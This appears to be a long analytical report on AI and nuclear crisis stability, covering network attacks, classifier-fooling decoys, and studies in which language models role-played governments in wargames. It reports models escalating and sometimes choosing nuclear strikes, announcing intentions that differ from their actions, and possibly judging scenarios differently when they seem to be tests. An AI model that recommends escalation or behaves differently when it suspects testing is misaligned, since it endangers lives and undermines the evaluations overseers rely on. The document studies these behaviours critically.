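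Horowitz's main evidence is the contrast between the United States and Russia. Senior American officials have sounded wary of AI in core nuclear tasks. While the B-21 bomber was in development, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted it to have a crew, especially for nuclear missions. Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it sees its conventional forces as weaker, and it has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. Two countries are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways, including their political systems. Horowitz calls the prediction an empirical question that the coming years will help answer.

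States may not recognise a rival's restraint. Horowitz uses the B-21 bomber as an example of American caution, but Ding and Jiang write that the United States plans both crewed and uncrewed versions and that they can't rule out a nuclear strike by an uncrewed one.

The prediction also covers only a state's use of AI in its own nuclear forces. A confident state can keep AI out of its launch procedures and still use it to track a rival's missiles. The rival then becomes less confident and, if Horowitz is right, more willing to take risks with AI. The United States' caution about AI in its own nuclear forces would not protect anyone from a false alarm in a Chinese or Russian system built in response to American tracking.

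China kept its policy of never using nuclear weapons first through decades when its ability to retaliate was doubtful, which counts against a simple version of this argument. Its new silos may change that, because they are useful for retaliation mainly if China can launch the missiles before the silos are hit. CSIS counted only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit, too few for it to consider the warning system robust. China could make launch on warning safer by adding sensors, which would take years, or it could try to use AI to get more out of the sensors it has.

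## Attacks on networks, deception and shared nuclear and conventional systems

A country that fears being tracked can hide its missiles or build more of them. It can also attack the satellites, communication links and computers that do the tracking, or feed them false data. The same satellites often also warn of nuclear attack, so an attempt to disrupt an army's surveillance can look like the start of a nuclear war.

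### How an advantage becomes a weakness

Networks make a military stronger but also give its enemies something to attack, which the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls the "capability/vulnerability paradox." *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) distinguishes digitally dependent forces, which can't manage without a network, from digitally enabled forces, which fight better with one but can manage without it.

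One of Schneider's examples is the radar that guides the SA-3, an older air-defence missile. The original version needs a skilled operator and has an advertised 50 per cent chance of destroying a target. A digital upgrade raises the advertised figure to 72 to 99 per cent, is easier to use and can receive targets from distant sensors. But hackers may be able to reach the new radar through its network, and operators who have only used the digital display may not notice when it shows a false picture. In 2007, Syrian air defences did not react when Israeli aircraft entered the country, and later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut the defences down.

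Dependence on a network can give both sides in a crisis a reason to strike first. Suppose one military has a fighting strength of 100 with its network and 30 without it, and its rival has a strength of 60. The rival expects to lose an ordinary battle, but if it disables the network first, it will be twice as strong as its opponent. The stronger military knows this, so it has a reason to destroy the rival's jammers and anti-satellite missiles before the rival can use them. If the stronger military kept a strength of 70 without its network, it would still be ahead after losing it, and both sides would have less reason to strike first. Schneider therefore considers digitally enabled forces the most stable and digitally dependent ones the most likely to end up in a war nobody intended.

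AI tends to increase dependence on networks and data. In a 2019 article on the same paradox, Schneider warned that greater centralisation and reliance on data could increase the incentives for instability. If a targeting cell of 20 people replaces one of 2,000, as the Maven exercises suggested it could, those 20 can't do the work by hand when the network fails.

The stronger side's incentive to strike first is the less convincing half of the argument. Bombs can destroy a jammer, but they can't remove malicious code already inside a network, so the stronger side might strike first and lose its network anyway. The weaker side can't be sure of success either, because a routine software update may close the gap it planned to exploit. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues for asking how cyber capabilities escalate a conflict under particular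 geopolitical conditions, rather than whether they do so in general.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The timing supports the claim that networks make valuable first targets, but Russia had already decided to invade, so the network's weakness did not cause the war.

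Jamming has continued throughout the war in Ukraine. After a visit there, Scharre (2024) reports in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones were remotely piloted and useless without a link to their operators, so both armies were jamming those links. This is good evidence that modern forces depend on their networks, but weaker evidence that striking first gives an advantage, since years of jamming have not let either side cripple the other with a single blow.

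### Satellites with two jobs

Specialists use "entanglement" for the many ways nuclear and conventional forces overlap. Shared command and warning systems are among the most dangerous. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao 2018) points out that American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attacks but also alert defences against conventional missiles. Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack one only to protect its own satellites.

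Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls an attack "incidental" when the attacker wants to weaken conventional operations but also damages nuclear command. Acton thinks such attacks are becoming more likely and more harmful. Non-nuclear weapons can threaten more of the systems used for nuclear command, war plans increasingly include attacks on them, and cost-cutting since the Cold War has left American nuclear command with fewer backups.

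New weapons can also turn a nuclear warning system into a conventional target. Satellites could detect the launch of a long-range hypersonic glider, which early-warning radars would largely miss. If the United States deployed such gliders with conventional warheads, it would gain a reason to attack Russian warning satellites that may previously have had no role in a conventional war. AI could have a similar effect without any new weapon. If fusion software extracts data useful to conventional forces from a nuclear warning sensor, an enemy has a new reason to attack that sensor. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) quotes an American general who wanted communications that allow "seamless integration of conventional and nuclear forces".

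A government that loses a shared satellite may wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack is coming, an error that Acton and colleagues call "misinterpreted warning". Even if it doesn't, it may worry that it will soon be unable to find the enemy's nuclear launchers, and decide to act while it still can, a problem they call the "damage-limitation window". This second risk applies especially to the United States, which plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war by attacking the enemy's nuclear forces. In 2018, the American government threatened to consider nuclear retaliation for attacks on its command and warning systems.

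### From a jammed satellite to a nuclear alert

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, are fighting a conventional war. A satellite that detects missile launches is helping A shoot down B's conventional missiles, so B jams the satellite's link to the ground. But A also relies on that satellite, together with its radars, to warn of nuclear attack.

Meanwhile, A has been bombing bases near B's nuclear launchers, and B moves the launchers to keep them safe. A's technicians then find B's code on a computer at the satellite's ground station. B put it there to collect intelligence, but the technicians can't rule out that it is meant to do damage.

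A now has three warning signs. Suppose its analysts put the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 per cent before the signs appeared, and each sign is three times as likely if B is preparing such an attack as if it is not. Software that treats the signs as independent will multiply the odds by 27 and raise the estimate to about 21 per cent. But if all three are part of the same conventional campaign and always occur together, they should count as one sign, and the correct estimate is about 3 per cent.

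At 21 per cent, A's leaders feel they have to act. They put bombers on alert, send missile submarines to sea and bomb the jammer, which is deeper inside B than any earlier target. B's leaders know that the jamming was meant only to help their conventional missiles, so they see no innocent reason for A to ready its nuclear forces. They suspect a first strike and prepare their own missiles for launch. Both countries are now on nuclear alert, and A has lost the satellite that could have exposed a false alarm from its radars.

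### Would either side launch?

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing*, doubt that entanglement could plausibly lead to nuclear war. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because leaders who fear losing their missiles can also hide them, negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons or surrender. A deliberate nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate would invite the strike those leaders want to avoid, which keeps the threshold for striking first high.

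They also object that a bomber detected 100 kilometres away and flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour arrives in six minutes, probably too little time to identify it, consult national leaders and launch a missile. They argue that entanglement can be stabilising, because China's many missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads give an attacker far more targets to destroy. In their studies of the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, they found no case in which such systems led a government to choose nuclear escalation.

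This is a strong case against a deliberate launch, but the war between A and B ends with both sides on alert, not with a launch. Several of the alternatives that Kroenig and Massa list, such as dispersing launchers and sending submarines to sea, are the steps that frightened the other side. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press argues that the danger comes from the risky steps governments may take to protect their arsenals during a crisis. Kroenig and Massa concede that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly make a nuclear accident more likely.

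A recent case partly supports them. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. The Washington Post reported that American officials were worried about such attacks, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. It would have had much more reason to do so if the United States had attacked the same radar.

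### Fooling the machine

A country can also leave its rival's network running and feed it false information. It can build decoys that look like launchers to a camera or radar, send false radio traffic from an empty forest, or alter a real launcher's appearance so that a classifier mislabels it. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* sums up the military use of AI as "find and fool". Software is faster and better than people at finding objects in a cluttered scene, but it is easy to deceive.

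Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side that hides more than the side that searches. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) explains why the hider may have this advantage. A military can record its own launchers in every detail and use the recordings to train a "fog of war machine", software that plans decoys and false signals. The searcher has to learn from incomplete data that may already contain fakes.

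Decoys and disguise protect launchers in different ways. Suppose a country hides 100 real launchers among 900 decoys, and an attacker's classifier recognises 99 of the real ones and mistakes a tenth of the decoys for launchers. The attacker has 189 apparent targets. If the decoys are better and the classifier mistakes half of them for launchers, the attacker has 549 apparent targets and needs more weapons, but can still destroy 99 launchers. If the country instead disguises its real launchers so well that the classifier misses ten, those ten survive however many weapons the attacker has.

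Geist also argues that more data won't reliably solve the searcher's problem. As Lin explains in a review of the book, a computer needs a theory of which reports to distrust, and it can't get one from the reports alone. The number of possible interpretations also grows quickly. If a satellite photographs ten identical trucks twice, there are about 3.6 million (10!) ways to match the trucks between the two pictures. A third picture raises the number to about 13 trillion. Computers can efficiently find the best match between two pictures, but no known method guarantees the best match for three or more in a practical time as the number of trucks grows.

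Lin points out that this result applies to the worst case. Most battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The objection is fair for conventional war, where finding most of the launchers is useful. It is weaker for a disarming strike, which requires finding nearly all of them, and a rival trying to hide them will make the problem as hard as it can.

Hiders also face problems, because they don't know exactly which sensors and software they need to fool, and a decoy that fools a camera may not fool a radar. Geist and Blumenthal note that commanders have often been reluctant to spend resources on deception, because a trick the enemy sees through is worse than no trick at all.

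### Does confusion deter?

Deception can make a crisis safer even though it leaves a government worse informed. In the earlier example, better tracking and warning gave a government a reason to strike, because its threshold for striking fell from 40 to 15 per cent while its estimate of the chance of an enemy attack fell only from 30 to 20 per cent. If the rival's decoys and false signals undo both improvements, the two figures return to their earlier levels and the government waits. But if the confusion also makes the rival look more threatening and raises the estimate to 45 per cent, above the 40 per cent threshold, the government strikes.

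The effect therefore depends on what the government is unsure about. It is less likely to attack if it doubts where a rival's missiles are, but more likely to if it can't tell whether the rival is about to fire them. A country would ideally confuse the sensors used to find its launchers without affecting those used to warn of an attack, but entanglement makes that difficult because the same sensors may do both.

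Deception also deters only if the attacker suspects it. A government that mistakes 100 decoys for the enemy's whole force may attack with complete confidence. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023) argues that emerging technologies gave Russia an inflated view of its strength, which contributed to its invasion of Ukraine. When the technologies failed to deliver victories, Moscow relied more on nuclear threats.

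Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world", even though Geist thinks concealment can preserve deterrence. They warn that governments will struggle to build trust if each suspects the other of staging whatever it reveals. That would also make it harder to use AI to verify treaties.

### Backups, separation and practice

The simplest protection is to have more than one link. If an enemy has a 50 per cent chance of cutting each of four independent links, at least one will survive 94 per cent of the time. If all four run the same faulty software, one attack may cut them all, and the chance that any survives falls to 50 per cent. The KA-SAT attack disabled thousands of modems at once in this way. Ukraine received terminals for Starlink, a different satellite network, within days.

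Governments could also give their nuclear forces separate satellites and communications, so that an enemy could blind conventional forces without affecting nuclear ones. This would be expensive, and Acton and colleagues doubt that every government wants it. China may prefer to keep its forces entangled because the risk of hitting nuclear missiles helps deter American attacks on conventional ones. Russia's main obstacle is cost. Acton suggests cheaper steps, such as teaching commanders how an enemy might misread their attacks. If relations improve, governments could also agree not to test anti-satellite weapons at the high altitudes where the most important warning satellites orbit.

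Schneider's main remedy is for forces to keep manual equipment and practise fighting without the network. Older technology can also be harder to hack, as Schneider observed of a nuclear command system that American auditors criticised in 2016 for still using floppy disks. Manual backups cost money, and practising with them takes time from training on more effective digital methods. The backups reduce a rival's incentive to attack the network only if the rival knows about them, so a military that can fight without its network has good reason to hold some of these exercises in public.

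## What language models recommend in simulated crises

Military staffs now use language models to help interpret an enemy's intentions and draft courses of action, so it matters whether the models tend to recommend force or restraint. Because real crises are too rare to show this, researchers have tested models in simulated crises, either by having them play governments over many turns or by asking them to pick one action from a short list.

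### The first games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. In each game, a single language model played eight invented nations, which had names such as Red and Purple and histories loosely modelled on real countries. The nations interacted for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. A second model described the consequences at the end of each day.

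The researchers tested five models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral world, an invasion and a cyberattack. The researchers scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict: −2 for a peaceful step, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike.

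All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. GPT-3.5 was the most aggressive of the four fully trained models. Its average escalation score in the neutral world rose from about 10 to 26. In some games the score jumped unpredictably by more than half in a single day. Every model also built up its armed forces, although it could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly one action in 500. GPT-4-Base, which once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it," used them in about one action in 14.

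The scoring gives an act of posturing more weight than a peaceful step, so a nation that did equal amounts of both would count as escalating. Most of the increases in score between the start and end of the games were not statistically significant. No people played the same game, so the scores can't show whether the models were more warlike than a human government would have been.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame. The 214 experts formed 48 teams, which advised an American president during a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The game had two rounds and 21 possible actions. Between the rounds, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game 80 times in each configuration. Before choosing actions,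 the models wrote out a discussion among an imaginary team of six.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. The models were more cautious than the experts on some choices and less cautious on others. In the first round, they were more likely to order the crew to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their recommendations.

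The experts were often aggressive too. Human teams that had de-escalated in the first round still chose aggressive actions in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. The results depend on the model, the round and the instructions. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the human teams when they chose actions without first writing a discussion. Even so, later papers sometimes cite this study as proof that language models are more aggressive than experts.

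### A benchmark and some simple fixes

Games take a long time to run and their results are hard to compare. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, used a questionnaire instead. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers inserted different countries to produce 66,473 questions. They asked seven 2024-generation models these questions, repeating them five times for the commercial models.

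Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the models that recommended it least. When the options also included a threat, the small Llama model chose force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger Llama model. With only two options, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia.

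Users may be able to change how a given model behaves. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral version of the eight-nation game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They varied its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and added short instructions to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

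| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | – | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction reduced nuclear strikes from about six across the ten unmodified games to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that the models' tendencies can be changed, but every version still escalated by the end of the game, and the researchers didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. The ease of the fix is also a concern, because an officer could just as easily write an instruction that makes the model more aggressive.

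### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other. Each played the leader of one of two nuclear-armed powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of accidentally escalating further.

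At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Each model took 14 turns as a leader, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, with these results:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule made an action it had already chosen more severe. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions and random choices would have produced about 170 of them.

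These results are alarming, but the rules and prompts encouraged escalation. Whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The game counted an all-out nuclear exchange as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a leader who launched alone could win. One scenario included a warning that the enemy might launch within hours and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In the earlier first-strike formula, this makes the value of striking first (F) far higher than the value of being struck (S). If continued peace is worth 0, F is −10 and S is −100, striking makes sense once the chance of an attack exceeds 10 per cent. The prompt describes an attack as almost certain, so a model that strikes has solved the problem it was given. In one such game, however, Claude de-escalated, citing the possibility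 that each side was misreading the other's defensive preparations.

The most extensive test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five other American and Chinese models. The researchers varied the countries and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

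In the 76 escalation scenarios, models chose from five options: do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use them. They picked one of the two nuclear options in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of responses, compared with the 40 per cent expected from random choice. Almost all of these nuclear responses were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's responses, and none of Claude's.

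Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and chose "no escalation" most often, at 58 per cent, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

### What produces these results

GPT-5.2 took part in both of the 2026 experiments. It used nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in the benchmark, but in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. Those games lasted 11 turns on average, so at a rate of 2 per cent a turn it would have used nuclear weapons in only about a fifth of them. Much of its behaviour must therefore be due to the game itself.

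Deadlines are one likely cause of escalation. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost to every other model. With a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games against them. Payne argues that time pressure overcame a habit of restraint. But the deadlines came with different stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, so the games can't isolate the effect of time. The rules also gave a losing player good reason to gamble, because the side with more territory at the deadline won everything.

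The wording of a prompt can change what a model recommends even when the facts stay the same. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear choices by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to say whether a country should launch a nuclear strike, yet all nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, and both large benchmarks used only English.

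A model's recommendations also depend on the options it is given. In the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but mostly chose threats when they were an option. The 2026 study tested this directly by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control, and all 14 of the latter proposed conditional cooperation. In the main test, GLM and Gemini had refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time, which looks less hostile given that the only alternative was to cooperate unconditionally.

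Labelling advisers as pacifists or sociopaths changed nothing in the Taiwan game, but changing the country a model advises can change its recommendations a great deal. When asked what North Korea should do, the eight models in the benchmark chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. In a sample of responses with China as the acting state, a quarter mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The gap may also reflect what people write about North Korea, and the results can't be used to separate the two explanations.

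Training text is the hardest cause to test, because companies don't disclose what they use. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars write more about how crises escalate than about how they calm down, and that models pick up this imbalance from the text, but nobody has confirmed this. There is better evidence that later training matters, since GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons much more than GPT-4, though the comparison is imperfect because the base model was given a shorter record of past events.

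### From playing a president to briefing one

A model playing a president has a goal, a rival and no one to overrule it, while one used by a military staff is more likely to prepare summaries and options for someone else to judge. It can mislead that person without recommending an attack. None of these experiments required a model to work out from conflicting reports whether an attack was coming. The researchers supplied the facts, but in a real crisis people often disagree about what the facts are.

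The forecasts in Payne's games come closest to that kind of work. On a scale that runs up to 1,000 for all-out war, Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. But between 6 and 11 per cent of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points too low, and some of these errors decided the game. Near the end of one 12-turn game, Claude interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened the enemy's cities and won. Average accuracy alone would have given a staff little warning of such an error.

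The run-to-run differences apply more directly to staff work. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, and ten headquarters each ask it once. The chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, and the officers there would have no way of knowing that the model usually recommends something else. Asking the same question many times would be an easy way to reveal the disagreement, and one that no human adviser could offer, but it would not show which answer was right.

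Comparisons with people are still rare, as *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) points out, and the 2026 benchmark has none. Human players also know that nobody will die, so they may take risks they would avoid in office. Models may also detect that a scenario is artificial, a problem raised in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026). No government has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but that record isn't a clean comparison either because, as Payne notes, the world may have been lucky.

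### Would the advice steady a crisis?

These experiments give limited support to the idea that AI advice would calm a confrontation. Recent models almost never recommend nuclear use when asked a single question, and a short instruction made even a weak model much less aggressive. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

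But that restraint was least reliable under the conditions that define a crisis, when time is short and leaders believe their country's survival is at stake. It also depended on the opponent. Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn when it played against itself. GPT-5.2's opponents came to predict that it would hold back and escalated against it, although the rules rewarded that escalation. These results are only illustrations, because 21 games are too few to give reliable rates.

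It is most important to test the models that armed forces use, with the same instructions, data and options they have in service. A government could run its own model through the same crisis hundreds of times, with and without a deadline, to see where its recommendations change. It could not test a rival's model this way, so it could not tell whether that model would recommend talks or an attack in response to a pause.

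## How people use machine advice under pressure

Governments that promise to keep a "human in the loop" rely on that person to notice the machine's mistakes. A user who follows a wrong recommendation makes what psychologists call an error of commission. In an error of omission, the system raises no alert and the user fails to act. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch because there is nothing on the screen to approve or reject.

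Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a system produces 100 recommendations and 23 are wrong, as in the earlier five-step example. An officer who rejects one in ten at random approves 90, and about 23 per cent of those are still wrong. Review lowers that percentage only if the officer rejects wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones. An officer who rejects half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones approves about 81, of which 14 per cent are wrong, and discards about eight right ones.

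### Too much trust and too little

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the eleven objects they hit, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

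According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals with them, and its computers' output appears to the crew as icons. A crew member who doubted an icon would have had to identify the aircraft some other way, very quickly. Automation bias is only part of the explanation for the accidents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame them partly on faults in the tracking and identification systems and partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Army psychologist John Hawley, in a report for the American think tank CNAS (2017), also describes a mixture of human and machine failures.

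An Army Research Laboratory team recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise a Patriot crew needs. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the defence secretary, later reinforced both recommendations.

People can also reject sound advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. More scepticism towards the machine, which might have helped the Patriot crews, would not have helped here.

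### Errors with a reliable aid

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and half had only the flight instruments. The students without the aid monitored the flight better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when fully accurate instruments contradicted it. The students were not trained pilots, but they could check the aid against a source that was always right, which officers in a crisis usually cannot do.

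In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated aid did not flag and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unflagged events.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence they had expected but that had not been there. An officer's sincere claim to have checked a target is therefore weak evidence that the check took place.

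### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects people's willingness to follow it. They recruited about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more, with 10 seconds to answer in easier rounds and 7 in harder ones. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained.

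Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more experience and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Participants were most likely to follow a well-tested human analyst, but they followed a partly tested AI more often than a partly tested human.

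These figures measure reliance on AI, not over-reliance, because changing an answer is right when the advice is correct. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right (53 per cent), about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. People who know they are guessing have good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. In a headquarters the machine's label often comes first, so deference there may be greater.

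In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

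The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was partly tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably inflated. The 702 members of the public had five easy rounds each, and about 45 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, which gives about 1,580 easy trials with advice. The comparison uses 1,592 trials, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice.

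The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, which is encouraging, but the cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may be responsible, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A participant's AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which fits poorly with the earlier finding about experience. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, after the release of ChatGPT, and all came from one American institution. They were not in danger during the test, unlike an operator who has to identify an aircraft that may be about to attack.

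### Officials and experts in crisis games

Identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise about more senior decisions, run for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Policy specialists and AI researchers advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. Over several rounds, AI took on more of the work of nuclear command, first combining data, then supporting decisions, and finally choosing targets.

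The players trusted human sources more than machines and discounted the AI's advice. They wanted to know how accurate the systems were, how the military had tested them and whether an enemy had tampered with their data. Some argued that leaders have learned how far to doubt intelligence from human sources but not how far to doubt an algorithm. Others thought their colleagues overestimated human accuracy. Policy specialists tended to distrust systems they found hard to understand, whether or not those systems were technically realistic.

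Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the size of the gap in trust, and what people say in a discussion may differ from what they do in an emergency. The players worried that decision-makers might trust AI too much. Some weren't comfortable using the systems but were willing to leave them running during the crisis to see how accurate they were. That could be risky, because an assessment on a screen may influence people who have decided not to rely on it.

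Each side's beliefs about the other's AI can also affect a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two games held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They represented a country whose ally was being threatened by a nuclear-armed rival. Two randomly assigned groups received the same information, except that only one knew how advanced the rival's AI was. The rival's moves were scripted and became more aggressive in each of three rounds.

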